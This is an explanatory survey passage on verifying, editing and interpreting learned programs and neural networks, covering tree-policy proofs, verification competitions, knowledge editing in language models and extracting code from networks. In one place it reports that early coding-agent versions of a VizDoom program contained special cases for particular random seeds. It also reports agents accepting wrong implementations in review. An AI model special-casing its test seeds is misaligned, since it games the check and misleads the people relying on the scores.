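Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that the paddle never misses, however long the game lasts. They first reduced this to a claim about 40 steps. The ball always has some minimum vertical speed, so if it starts in the upper half of the box and the paddle doesn't miss, it returns to the upper half within 40 steps. The same argument then applies again. The tree's decisions and the ball's motion both follow linear formulas within each of a limited number of regions, so every step can be written as a set of linear constraints. They then ran Z3, a widely used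 solver, to search for a starting position from which the ball does not return.

Z3 found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues tried two repairs. One added a node at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in that region, and the other made the paddle one unit longer. With either repair, Z3 proved that the controller never loses. Each check took less than five seconds. The original network did not have this fault, but they had no way of knowing whether it had others.

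The proof requires exact equations for the game. The researchers had none for the Atari version of Pong, so there they checked a narrower property, how far the inputs can move before the policy chooses a different action. For a tree, a program can compute the distance to the nearest input that reaches each leaf with a different action, then take the smallest distance. This took under three seconds per position for a tree with 769 nodes. Reluplex, a leading network verifier at the time, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four positions and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Reluplex was checking a separately trained network, and to a coarser precision.

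A tree of that size is easy for a solver to analyze but hard for a person. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that one can always extract the rules that led to an action from a VIPER tree, but nobody can work through a deep tree by hand.

Proofs can also cover less than they seem to. In another task, a cart has to move while keeping a pole upright. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that a three-node tree keeps the pole up, but only for the first ten time steps and under a linear approximation of the physics. In a version where the cart has to stay in place, both the tree and the network earned perfect scores, which only required that the pole not fall, but neither was stable in the engineering sense of settling towards the goal. To get a stable tree, the researchers had to train it to imitate a different controller, one computed from the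 equations of motion.

The following year, *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* reported a smoothness proof for its racing program that controls the accelerator by targeting one engine speed near the centre line and a slightly lower one elsewhere. Z3 proved in 0.49 seconds that if the engine-speed reading changes by less than 0.003 in total over a few consecutive steps, the accelerator setting changes by less than 0.63 from one step to the next.

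The guarantee is weak because it allows the accelerator, which runs from 0 to 1, to jump by almost two thirds of its range while the engine speed is nearly constant. A much tighter bound isn't possible for this program, because the target engine speed switches between 0.45 and 0.39 when the car crosses the edge of the central strip. The controller multiplies the error by 3.54, so the switch alone moves the accelerator by about 0.21. The proof also doesn't show whether the car stays on the road, because the constraints describe only the program.

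### Verifying networks

The same approach works for networks whose units output a sum or zero, because these networks also follow a linear formula within each region. For example, suppose the inputs to the three hand-set units that compute parity can take any value between 0 and 1, and a tester wants to prove that the output also stays between 0 and 1.

Let s be the sum of the three relevant inputs, which lies between 0 and 3. The units then have values of at most 3, 2 and 1, and the output combines them with weights 1, −2 and 2. These ranges alone show only that the output lies between −4 and 5. This estimate is loose because it ignores that the three units rise together. Splitting the problem into cases gives the exact output, which is s when s is at most 1, 2 − s when s is between 1 and 2, and s − 2 when s is above 2. In each case the output stays between 0 and 1.

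Most of the best verifiers compute bounds for the whole network and split into cases only where the bounds are too loose. Each extra unit they split on can double the number of cases, so a lot of the skill is in choosing where to split.

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares these tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a round with seven tools and 25 sets of problems, on networks ranging from about a hundred weights to 138 million. In a typical problem, the tool must determine whether a small change to an image can change its classification, whether an output stays within a given range, or whether a larger input always produces a larger output. In the main track, the winning tool solved 2,575 problems, 1,493 by proof and 1,082 by finding a counterexample.

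One set of problems concerns 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. When researchers first posed these problems, some took days to solve and attempts at others never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each problem.

The questions about larger networks are narrow. Some questions about the network with 138 million weights allow only one pixel to change. Others test whether an image classifier gives the same answer when a camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre. The vision transformers in the competition had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. For text, the verifiers checked a classifier with 128 middle units, but not the language model that converts sentences into numbers for it.

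Verifiers also make mistakes. Under strict checking, three tools gave 62 wrong or unsupported answers, 55 of them from SobolBox, which relies on sampling and doesn't offer real proofs. The organizers also found that some counterexamples broke a property on one machine but not on another, because computers round numbers differently. When they accepted counterexamples within a millionth of breaking the property, the total rose to 495, with 437 from SobolBox. The winning tool had none under either standard. Still, a property proved for exact arithmetic may fail by a tiny margin on the hardware that runs the network.

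VNN-COMP checks a network on its own, much as the smoothness proof checked the racing program without the car. Sasaki (2026) reports on a second competition, which checks networks together with the system they control, as the Pong proof did for a tree. VNN-COMP scheduled its next round for July 2026.

Verifiers for ordinary software have a longer-running contest, and *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) describes its 15th edition. Most of the learned programs in the earlier sections are written in Python, which is not one of the languages in that title. So a mature verifier isn't necessarily available for a learned program just because it is code.

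### What no tool can decide

The proofs above concern particular short programs. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, rules out a tool that could do the same for every program. The theorem covers any property of what programs compute, such as "flipping the first bit can change the label", that some programs have and others don't. No algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has such a property.

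A short argument shows why. Suppose such an algorithm existed, and apply it to this function, where `mystery` stands for any code at all:

```
def label(bits):
    mystery()
    return bits[0]
```

If `mystery` finishes, the function returns the first bit, so flipping that bit changes the label. If `mystery` runs forever, the function never returns a label, so flipping the bit changes nothing. The algorithm could therefore be used to determine whether any given piece of code finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

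The theorem doesn't rule out tools that sometimes return no answer, or proofs about particular programs. A time limit also avoids it. Singhal and colleagues reject any candidate program that doesn't return an answer within a fixed time. If the same limit applies whenever the program runs, and running out of time counts as an output, then testing the program on every string of length 100 would settle any question about its behavior on those strings, but this would take an impractical 2^100 runs.

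A network without loops always finishes after a fixed number of operations, so Rice's theorem does not apply to it. In this respect an ordinary network is easier to analyze than an unrestricted Python program.

### Which models make explanations cheap?

Even when a question has an answer, finding it may take too long. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares three kinds of model by how hard it is to answer questions about their decisions. All the models take bits as inputs and return 0 or 1.

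The first kind is the free binary decision diagram, a generalization of the decision tree. Like a tree, it tests one input at a time and branches on the result, but its branches can rejoin. "Free" means that no path tests the same input twice. The comparison also includes linear models, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold, and neural networks whose hidden units output either a sum or zero.

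Their questions are easy to answer for the three-bit parity rule and the string 0110100010. Changing one input is enough to change the label. The second, fifth and ninth bits determine the label regardless of the other bits, and no smaller set does. If only the second bit is fixed, 256 of the 512 possible strings have the label 1. The table shows how hard the same questions are in general.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
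|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change the answer? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs settle the answer? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a set of at most k inputs that settles the answer? | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many strings get the answer 1? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

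An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a polynomial-time way to find one in every case. For a coNP-complete problem, the same is true of counterexamples. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder, because even checking a proposed solution means solving a coNP-type problem. #P-complete problems involve counting the solutions, which is probably harder still.

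The first row has a simple explanation. In a linear model, each input pushes the total up or down by a known amount, so the cheapest way to change the answer is to flip the inputs with the largest effect. In a decision diagram, a program can start at the final answers and work backwards, recording at each node the fewest changes needed to reach the other answer. In a network, the effect of one input can depend on all the others. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) found the same pattern for the opposite question, how many inputs can change without changing the answer. (For the parity rule it is nine out of ten, all seven irrelevant bits and two of the relevant ones.)

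These results describe how the work of analyzing a model grows with its size in the worst case, so a small network can still be easier to analyze than a huge tree. Barceló and colleagues also do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, since most definitions depend on what people can understand.

The simpler models are limited in what they can represent, compactly or at all. For example, no linear model can compute parity (whether the number of 1s is odd), even for two bits. A decision tree can, but it needs 1,024 leaves for ten hidden positions and 2^100 for all 100 bits. With a tree that large, even answering a question in time proportional to its size is impractical. A decision diagram needs only 19 decision nodes for ten positions and 199 for a hundred, because at each stage it only has to track whether the count so far is odd.

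Unrestricted code is no better than a network in this comparison. A Python function can check whether its input solves a logic puzzle, so deciding whether any input makes it return 1 means deciding whether the puzzle has a solution. Networks can encode the same puzzles, and one set of problems in the 2025 competition is 100 random puzzles translated into networks. The organizers know which puzzles have solutions, so the set also tests the verifiers.

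So the language matters more than whether the model is code. The racing programs use a language with arithmetic, conditions and standard controllers but no loops, so a solver has only a few paths to consider. Decision trees are more restricted still. The rule sets that Kumar and colleagues learned for tables also have no loops, but they add up weighted rules, which makes them more like a small network than a tree. Questions about them can be NP-hard in general, but in practice most are small enough for a computer to check every combination of rules that can apply. Ten rules have at most 1,024 combinations.

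A restricted program can lose this advantage when it is combined with a network. Testers often care only about realistic inputs, since an explanation that involves a 12-year-old with a doctorate isn't very useful. *Hard to Explain* (2024) considers the case where a network classifies inputs as realistic or unrealistic. Questions like those in the table then become as hard as they are for the network, even if the model being explained is linear.

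### The model and the world

All these methods reveal facts about a model. In the census program of Kumar and colleagues, one rule that applies only to married people adds about 1.04 to the score for a high income. Changing "married" to "divorced" in the record of someone the rule covers removes that 1.04. This is an exact fact about the program, but it doesn't show that a divorce would reduce the person's income, because marriage may go along with other things that affect pay.

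With a code world model, it is easier to confuse facts about the program with facts about its environment, because the program is built to answer what-if questions about that environment. Many of the programs for Aguilar Martín's chess-like game lacked the rule about who wins at the 100-move limit. If a tester sets up a position at the limit and gives one player two extra pieces, such a program predicts a draw, as it does for any other number of pieces. A solver could prove that the number of pieces never affects the program's result at the limit, but this is not true of the game.

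The word "verified" can hide this difference. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, a program counts as verified if it runs and never breaks the declared conditions. When a small language model with 3 billion weights wrote the programs, all of them passed this check, but none reproduced every branch of the true rules. The paper warns that a world with subtly wrong rules is "a confidently-wrong teacher". In its experiments, a language model trained on correctly labelled examples from 128 small tasks solved 40% of new tasks, compared with 6% when the labels were corrupted.

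If the true rules are available as code, as they are for a board game, a solver can sometimes prove that a learned program agrees with them in every case. No such code exists for a market or an epidemic, so a tester can only compare the program's predictions with what happens. A rule that rarely applies may be missing from those observations too.

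## What happens when learned code is edited?

A programmer can move the parity rule to another position by changing one character, the 4 in the list of positions:

```
def label(bits): return sum(bits[i] for i in (1, 5, 8)) % 2
```

The function now reads the sixth bit instead of the fifth. Its label changes on exactly the strings whose fifth and sixth bits differ, which is half of all strings. The programmer can work this out before running anything. On 0110100010 the fifth bit is 1 and the sixth is 0, so the label goes from 1 to 0. A regression test that stored the old label for this string would fail, which exposes the edit if it was a mistake, but if the change was intended, the programmer has to update the test too.

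The number of characters in an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Replacing the final 2 with a 3 is just as small a change, but it makes the function return the remainder after division by three. Strings with two of the three relevant bits set then get 2, which is not a label, and strings with all three set get 0 instead of 1. The effects of both edits are easy to predict because the function has one line and nothing else depends on it. Programs that play games are longer, and several of their parts usually affect the same decision.

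### From 387 to 864 points in Breakout

Weng's *Learning Beyond Gradients* records the edits to one such program. Weng maintained EnvPool, a collection of simulated environments, and wanted programs that could play its games well enough to test them but took less computation to run than a neural network. The coding agent Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, wrote one for the Atari game Breakout, in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. The game has two walls worth 432 points each, so the maximum score is 864.

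Weng first asked for a strategy that solves Breakout, and the result was mediocre. A low score could mean that the program had confused the controls, misread the ball's position or followed a bad strategy. Weng then asked the agent, Codex, to record every trial, make videos and look for the cause of each failure. Codex found the paddle and the ball by their colours on screen, then searched the console's 128 bytes of memory for values that changed as they moved. The first program to use those values scored 99 points, and a later version scored 387.

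The 387-point program returned the ball reliably, but the ball had settled into a repeating path that hit no more bricks. Someone who saw only the score might have kept improving the returns. Codex inspected the video and the last few dozen steps of the game, then added code that shifts the paddle's target after 1,024 steps without a point. In condensed form:

```
offset = 0
if steps_since_reward >= 1024:
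    offset = (12, -12, 6, -6)[phase]
target = landing_point + offset
```

The phase changes every 256 steps, so the program uses four different pixel shifts. In Breakout, the ball's angle depends on where it hits the paddle, so a small shift sends the ball along a new path. The score rose to 507.

The program then missed fast balls near the bottom of the screen. When a ball was falling towards the paddle, the program calculated the landing point, including bounces off the side walls. In all other cases, it aimed for where the ball would be in six steps. With a fast, low ball, this moved the paddle too far. Codex added a branch for such balls that aims only three steps ahead, and the score rose to 839.

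The last 25 points took more searching, and many of the changes that Codex tried had no effect. One cause of the remaining failures was the shift that broke loops, which had earlier raised the score to 507. When only a few bricks were left, it also pulled the paddle away from balls that the paddle should have hit. Codex changed the program so that, once the score reaches 432, the shift shrinks as the ball approaches, from the full 12 pixels when the ball is eight or more steps away to 6 pixels at four steps and none at contact. Codex also corrected for the paddle's position lagging one step behind the command. The final program scored 864 in all three test games.

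Weng published commands that reproduce each stage, mostly by setting a repair's threshold to a billion so that it never takes effect. The evidence for each step is thin, because the scores of 387, 507 and 839 each come from one game with one random seed. Any change to the paddle's movement sends the ball along a different path, so luck may account for part of a jump in score. Between 839 and 864, the time limit rose from 27,000 to 108,000 steps and a further correction based on the balance of the remaining bricks came into use, so the two scores alone don't show which of these changes produced the last 25 points.

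Codex later replaced the memory reader with an image reader, which finds the paddle, ball and bricks by colour in each frame. The controller, which decides where to move the paddle, stayed largely the same. The new version scored 310, then 428, and reached 864 after seven games, or 14,504 steps. The final gain came from letting the shift fade throughout the game instead of only after 432 points. The two parts were not fully independent, since the controller needed retuning even though the image reader supplied the same kinds of measurements. Weng warns against presenting 14,504 steps as the number needed to learn Breakout from images, because the controller already existed.

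### Heuristic learning

Weng uses the term heuristic learning for a process in which a coding agent reads about a failure, edits the game-playing program, runs it again and records the result. The agent also maintains the tests, logs, replays and notes on failed ideas.

Training a neural network on a new task can overwrite what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Editing a program can also destroy an old ability, but the agent can save a regression test or a replay with a fixed random seed for that ability, and rerun it after every change to catch any loss.

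The loop also needs a step that removes code. In a later experiment on 57 Atari games, Weng told the agent to simplify the program after each new best score and to keep the simpler version only if the score didn't drop. Weng expects that without this step, the patches would pile up until even the agent couldn't maintain them.

Other researchers have adopted the method. Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026), in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, applied it to 13 simulated fluid-control problems, such as damping waves or mixing fluids. The coding agents could edit only the controller and use only the information that the benchmark makes public. Given the same number of simulations, their controllers matched or beat the best neural policy on 10 of the 13 problems. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) reports that game-playing programs improved after only a few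 runs, while further training a model's weights on a single game brought modest gains.

Neither result shows that a program still works after a long series of edits. Weng lists several ways it may fail. A patch can fix one case and break an older one, as the loop-breaking shift did in Breakout. It can also change an interface that other code relies on. A misleading note in the agent's memory can repeatedly send the agent in the wrong direction.

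Tests can also be too narrow. Early versions of the program for VizDoom, a first-person shooter, contained special cases for particular random seeds. The final version did not, and Weng reports its score over ten seeds.

### Coupling complexity

Weng defines coupling complexity as the number of interdependent states, rules, tests, feedback signals and past constraints that whoever edits the code must take into account. Lines of code don't measure it. A 500-line program with clear modules and good logs may be easier to maintain than an 80-line program in which every line affects every other.

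Dividing code into modules reduces the number of rules that can conflict when one is edited. If twenty rules all read and change one variable, an edit to any of them can affect the other nineteen, so 190 pairs could conflict. If a programmer divides them into four groups of five, and each group passes a single result to the others, there are ten pairs inside each group and six pairs of groups, or 46 in all. The Breakout program has few rules, but one repair interfered with another because the loop breaker, the branch for fast balls and the late-game correction all help determine where the paddle goes.

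Weng's working hypotheses are that stronger models can handle more coupling, and that clear feedback, tests and replays let the same model handle more. Weng gives no way to compute a program's coupling complexity, so if an agent fails, nobody can yet check whether the program exceeded the agent's limit.

### How often agents break working code

Tests on ordinary software give an idea of the risk of editing learned code. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents 280 sequences of 20 requests, based on the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent handled each request in a new conversation, starting from the code its earlier edits had left. Hidden tests checked whether the code met the new request and all earlier ones, but the agent never saw the results.

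An edit broke a previously passing test in 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model. The broken test usually covered the agent's own earlier work. If the risk were the same for every request, the chance of breaking something would be 1.3% to 2.8% per request. The table shows five of the ten models, with all figures in percent.

| Model | Sequences that passed every test at the end | Sequences in which an edit broke a passing test | New test failures repaired at the next request | New test failures repaired after one message |
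|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7 | 22.9 | 30.1 | 60.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2 | 35.1 | 12.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2 | 30.1 | 15.7 | 49.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 42.8 | 7.9 | 28.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2 | 42.4 | 22.4 | 35.8 |

The message in the last column told the agent only that verification had failed. Sending it after every failed request raised the share of completed sequences by 1 to 22 percentage points, but it also raised the share of sequences with a broken test by 3 to 9 points, so some repairs caused new damage.

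When all earlier requests had passed their tests, agents built on their own code almost as well as on the developers' code, with a difference of between −3.6 and +0.8 points. When the code contained an undetected mistake, the next request failed about twice as often. Having a second agent review the code was little help in finding such mistakes. Seven of the ten models accepted 77–95% of wrong implementations, and the other three rejected 41–58% of correct ones.

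*TensorBench* (2026) looked at agents' failed edits to a numerical computing framework. The share that broke at least one existing test ranged from 44.1% for Codex 5.3 to 65.4% for Gemini 3.1. In some cases, all the tests the agent added passed while an existing one failed.

These projects are larger than most learned programs, and their requests are for new features rather than improvements to one score. Weng's agent had an advantage over the agents of Cuadron and Gupta because it could play a full game after each edit and see the score. In that respect, Breakout resembles the condition with outside feedback. But a score reveals only damage that affects the games played, so an edit can break a rarely used branch without changing the score.

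### How to edit a fact in a network

Researchers have also tried to make small, targeted edits to networks, mostly to change single facts in language models. In 2022, a method called ROME introduced the best-known approach, locate-then-edit, and in 2023 MEMIT extended it to thousands of facts at once. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*.

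The "locate" step looks for the parts of the network that most influence the answer to a factual question. These are often blocks in the early layers that behave like a lookup table. One layer of the block turns the subject, say "the United States", into a list of numbers called a key, k. The next layer multiplies the key by a matrix of weights, W, to get a second list, called the value, which helps determine the answer.

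The "edit" step first uses gradient descent to find a value v that makes the model give the new answer. It then changes W so that k produces v. Let r be the difference between v and the old value Wk. The smallest change that works is

W_new = W + r kᵀ / (k·k)

where k·k is the sum of the squares of the numbers in k. Multiplying W_new by k gives Wk + r, which is v, as intended. But any other key k′ that goes through the same matrix also gets a new value, which differs from its old one by

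r × (k·k′) / (k·k)

The other fact is unaffected only if k·k′ is zero. If the two keys have the same length and overlap by 10%, the other fact's value moves by a tenth of r. After 1,000 such edits, the shifts would typically add up to about three times the size of r if their directions were random, and to a hundred times if they all pointed the same way. ROME and MEMIT use a refined formula that reduces but doesn't eliminate the effect on keys the model already uses.

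Changing the capital of France in a program's table of facts can't change the capital of Spain, because each key has its own entry, whereas all the facts in a block of the network share the same weights.

The formula also suggests why two edits about the same subject would interfere. The key comes from the subject, so both edits use nearly the same key. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) tested this with ROME, MEMIT and a similar method. The first edit in a series survived much less well when the last edit was about the same subject than when it was about a different one.

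### Many edits to the same weights

Published tests of methods for editing language models long reported success rates of about 96%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that language models had got wrong, edited in the right answers one at a time, and asked the questions again. On average, six methods succeeded in 38.5% of cases.

Most of the difference came from how earlier researchers had scored the answers. They gave the model the correct preceding words each time it produced a word, and ignored anything beyond the length of the correct answer. Without these aids, models often gave the right answer and then continued with repetitions or errors. One edited model, when asked when April Fools' Day ends, answered "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

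After 1,000 edits in a row, the average success rate fell to 9.3%. A simple form of fine-tuning did best, at 40.5%, but it also changed most of the answers to unrelated questions.

Damage from edits can also go unnoticed. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to each of two language models with about 7 billion weights, using several methods. In three of five combinations of model and method, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell to the level of guessing. The standard check of whether the edits had worked still gave a perfect score.

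Anand then looked at how the models used documents about facts that nobody had edited. Some documents were correct, and others were outdated or misleading. The unedited model answered 59.2% of the questions correctly. After 1,000 edits with MEMIT, this fell to 45.4%, although the MMLU score fell only from 62.8% to 60.5%. With a gentle form of fine-tuning, the MMLU score didn't change at all, but accuracy with the documents fell to 47.1%. (The test is deliberately hard, because every question came with conflicting documents.)

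MEMIT had changed five matrices, and Anand tried to find out which change had damaged the way the model weighed evidence. Applying any one change alone had almost no effect, and undoing any one removed only about half of the damage. The damage came from the five changes together, so checking one layer at a time would have missed it.

Newer methods work better after many edits. Liu and colleagues found that MEMIT and a successor, AlphaEdit, failed after about 2,000 sequential edits, whereas making 10,000 edits all at once worked well. They proved that the weights can grow in proportion to the number of edits when a method ignores earlier edits, but stay within a fixed limit when each new edit gives the same result as redoing all the edits together, as their method ensures. After 10,000 edits with this method, the model Qwen3-8B recalled 91.3% of the new facts and had lost little general ability.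 But it recalled only 49.0% of them when the questions were reworded, and scored only 8.8% on preserving unrelated answers.

*More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on unrelated questions. Its method keeps running averages of the signals that determine each edit and uses them to rescale the next one, which limits the size of the changes and makes them overlap less. After 20,000 edits, the model Mistral-7B recalled 87.4% of the new facts and scored 50.3% on unrelated questions, up from 48.1% before editing. Models edited with MEMIT and AlphaEdit scored zero on the same test. After 500,000 edits on another dataset, recall with the new method was still 74.5%.

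So only some methods of editing weights cause collapse after a thousand edits. However, Ma and colleagues used the field's customary measures, which makes their figures hard to compare with the 38.5% of Yang and colleagues, and they did not repeat Anand's test with conflicting documents. Progress also varies across kinds of model. In models that handle both pictures and text, *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy dropped sharply after only 50 edits with every method tested.

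Another approach, used in *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write as Code* (Kim, 2026), is to leave the weights unchanged and store each new fact as a separate record containing a subject, a key and an answer. The record takes effect only if the subject appears word for word in the recent text and the network's internal state closely matches the key. After 10,000 edits, the model correctly answered 99.9% of the edited questions and 97.4% of the reworded ones, and 98.2% of unrelated answers stayed the same. Fine-tuning the same model instead ruined its ability to predict text, and it recalled at most 36.3% of the edits.

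Anyone can read, change or delete one of Kim's records, much like an entry in a program's table. The network has only 103 million trained weights, and because records are matched word for word, a question using a nickname would not trigger the record. Still, the result suggests that storing each fact in its own place matters more for editing than whether the rest of the model is code.

### When an expert makes the edit

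Experts who know what is wrong with a model are often not programmers. Additive models let them make corrections directly. These models calculate a score by adding up a separate contribution from each variable, often represented as a curve.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model of this kind that predicts the risk of dying from pneumonia. It had learned to predict a lower risk for patients with asthma, because hospitals in the data usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could put those patients in danger. A doctor can remove the asthma contribution or make it positive. This changes the score of every patient with asthma by the same amount and leaves all other patients' scores unchanged.

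*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool for making such edits. Users can reshape a curve on the screen, see how the model's accuracy changes and undo the edit.

Accuracy on held-out patients is a poor test of the asthma edit because those patients received the same intensive care as the patients in the training data, so the corrected model will look worse on them. The doctor has to justify the edit with medical knowledge that the data don't contain. Other variables can also carry the same information as asthma. If a developer deletes asthma and retrains the model, a related variable, such as the use of an asthma drug, may reproduce part of its effect.

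The rule sets of Kumar and colleagues are also additive. One census rule adds about 1.04 to the score for a high income. Deleting it changes the prediction only for people it covers whose total score exceeds the threshold of zero by no more than 1.04. But boosting fits later rules to correct the errors of earlier ones, so the remaining rules still compensate for the deleted rule's errors.

### What keeps an edit local

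An edit is local if it changes only the cases it is meant to change. This is easiest to achieve when few other parts of the program use the edited part. For example, the list of positions in the parity function affects only one line, and the asthma contribution applies only to people with asthma, so editing it doesn't affect anyone else.

When parts of a program must share a variable, a programmer can limit how much each part may change it. Weng's program for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, began with a rhythmic gait that scored 3,162 points. Codex then added a planner that looks a few steps ahead and corrects the gait's command to each joint, but only within a fixed limit. The first version with the planner scored 3,635, and later tuning raised the average to about 6,000. A bad plan could still make the robot fall, but the limit kept any single correction from replacing the gait.

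Some code is easy to read but hard to edit. One of Weng's agents scored 400 points in the game Montezuma's Revenge with a fixed sequence of 86 moves. Lengthening an early move makes every later one happen at the wrong time.

Tests can reveal when an edit changes behavior it wasn't meant to change, though they don't prevent it, and some tests catch far more than others. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) measured this by inserting small faults into software and counting how many the tests caught. Existing regression tests caught 45.6%, and tests that coding agents had added to the same files caught 68.1%. The agents wrote most of their tests after making the fix, and few agents ran a test to see it fail first. A test that has never failed may not be checking anything, and running it on the old code, where it should fail, is a quick way to find out.

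## Can trained weights be read, or turned into code?

People often call neural networks black boxes. Anyone with a copy of an open model can print every weight, but there is usually no known rule that a person could follow to predict the outputs. A reader can work out such a rule for the parity network with three hand-set units. Trained weights are much harder to read, but several methods can now recover at least part of the rule.

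Part of the difficulty is superficial, because many different sets of weights compute the same function. The sixteen middle units of the small parity network can be arranged in any of 16! (about 21 trillion) orders without changing its outputs. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and constant while halving its outgoing weight also leaves every output the same. Training ends at an arbitrary one of these equivalent settings. Software can remove some of this arbitrariness before anyone looks for a rule.

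### From a recurrent network to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built MIPS, a system that does this and then writes the rule as Python code. It works on recurrent networks, which carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from one item of a sequence to the next. MIPS first searches for the smallest network that learns the task perfectly. It then rewrites the weights in a simpler, equivalent form and rounds those within 0.01 of a whole number. Next, it groups the hidden states that occur on the training data into clusters. Finally, it searches for short formulas that turn each state and input into the next state and the output.

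As an invented example, suppose a network reads a string bit by bit and outputs the parity so far. It needs to store only one bit, so its hidden state might be close to −0.8 after an even number of 1s and close to 1.3 after an odd number. MIPS would label these clusters 0 and 1. A four-row table then gives the next state for each combination of state and input bit, and the formula `(state + bit) % 2` reproduces the table. The whole program is a loop that applies this formula to each bit of the string.

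In one experiment, the hidden states of a network that adds binary numbers formed four clusters, one for each combination of output bit and carry bit. Other networks store whole numbers as evenly spaced points. If the hidden states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so the points can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5.

MIPS extracted a perfectly accurate program from a trained network for 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 of the 62 from examples of inputs and outputs. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not, so together they solved 43. Michaud and colleagues had already dropped every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly, so for each of the 30 tasks that MIPS failed, a network had learned the right answers but MIPS could not turn it into an accurate program.

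One step of MIPS also becomes impractical as networks store more bits, because it tries every way of matching clusters to combinations of bits. There are 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

Another approach is to train a network that is easy to convert. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen restricted a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, to discrete variables and simple operations, so that after training it converts exactly into a readable program. But as Hayes, Li and Andreas point out in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026), methods of this kind need a special architecture or training from scratch. They don't help with a network already trained in the ordinary way.

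### Attention heads as Python functions

Hayes and colleagues started from existing language models and tried to convert their attention heads into code. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attention head lets each token take in information from other tokens. The head gives those tokens shares that add up to 100%, such as 70% for the previous token, 20% for the first token in the text and 10% for another.

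The researchers recorded these shares while four models processed simple stories. For each head, they gave Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of the shares and asked for a Python function that computes the shares from the text alone. Doing this for all 1,664 heads cost about $150. BERT-base and GPT-2-small have 144 heads each, TinyLlama-1.1B has 704 and Llama-3B has 672.

A function's score is its overlap with the real attention. This is the sum of the smaller of the real and predicted shares for each token, divided by the sum of the larger ones. In the example above, if a function gives all the attention to the previous token, the smaller shares add up to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1.3, so the overlap is 54%. On Llama-3B, the best functions had an average overlap of 79%, which means they put about 12% of the attention on the wrong tokens. For GPT-2 and TinyLlama, the paper gives averages of 69% and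 74% in the main text but 61% and 67% in an appendix. The fit was worst for BERT.

For 96% of the heads in GPT-2 and nearly all of those in TinyLlama, the best function was one that Claude had written for a different head. In TinyLlama, a head's own function had an average overlap of only 28%. The functions therefore work more like a library of common patterns than like separate analyses of each head.

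In a stronger test, Hayes and colleagues ran models with the functions in place of the heads' own shares, starting with the best-matched heads. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average across three models. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so a 16% rise is like choosing between 11.6 tokens instead of 10. On six question-answering benchmarks, the models lost little accuracy until the functions had replaced 30–40% of the heads.

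A control experiment by Hayes and colleagues casts doubt on their conclusion that their method can almost completely capture what those heads do. Deleting the heads did about as well on the benchmarks as replacing them with functions, up to roughly half of the heads in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. Many of the easiest heads to imitate attend mainly to the first token, and the researchers suspect that these heads contribute almost nothing. A function that returns the first token accurately describes such a head but explains little about how the model answers questions.

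The functions do capture some of what the heads do, though. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads with these functions raised perplexity less than deleting the heads did, at every level tested. When the researchers inserted functions of the wrong type, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads replaced.

### What the code leaves unexplained

The functions predict only which tokens a head attends to. What the head copies from those tokens and how later layers use it still depend on ordinary weights, so understanding every function would not explain why the model produced a particular word.

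Even when code describes the right part of a network, a good average match can hide rare behavior. Some heads in Llama-3B usually attend to the first token but occasionally do something else. A function that always returns the first token fits them well but misses those exceptions. "The parity of three bits" also describes the faulty parity function well on average but leaves out its exception. Bastani and colleagues extracted decision trees for verification and avoided this problem only because they then used the tree itself, not the network, to play the game.

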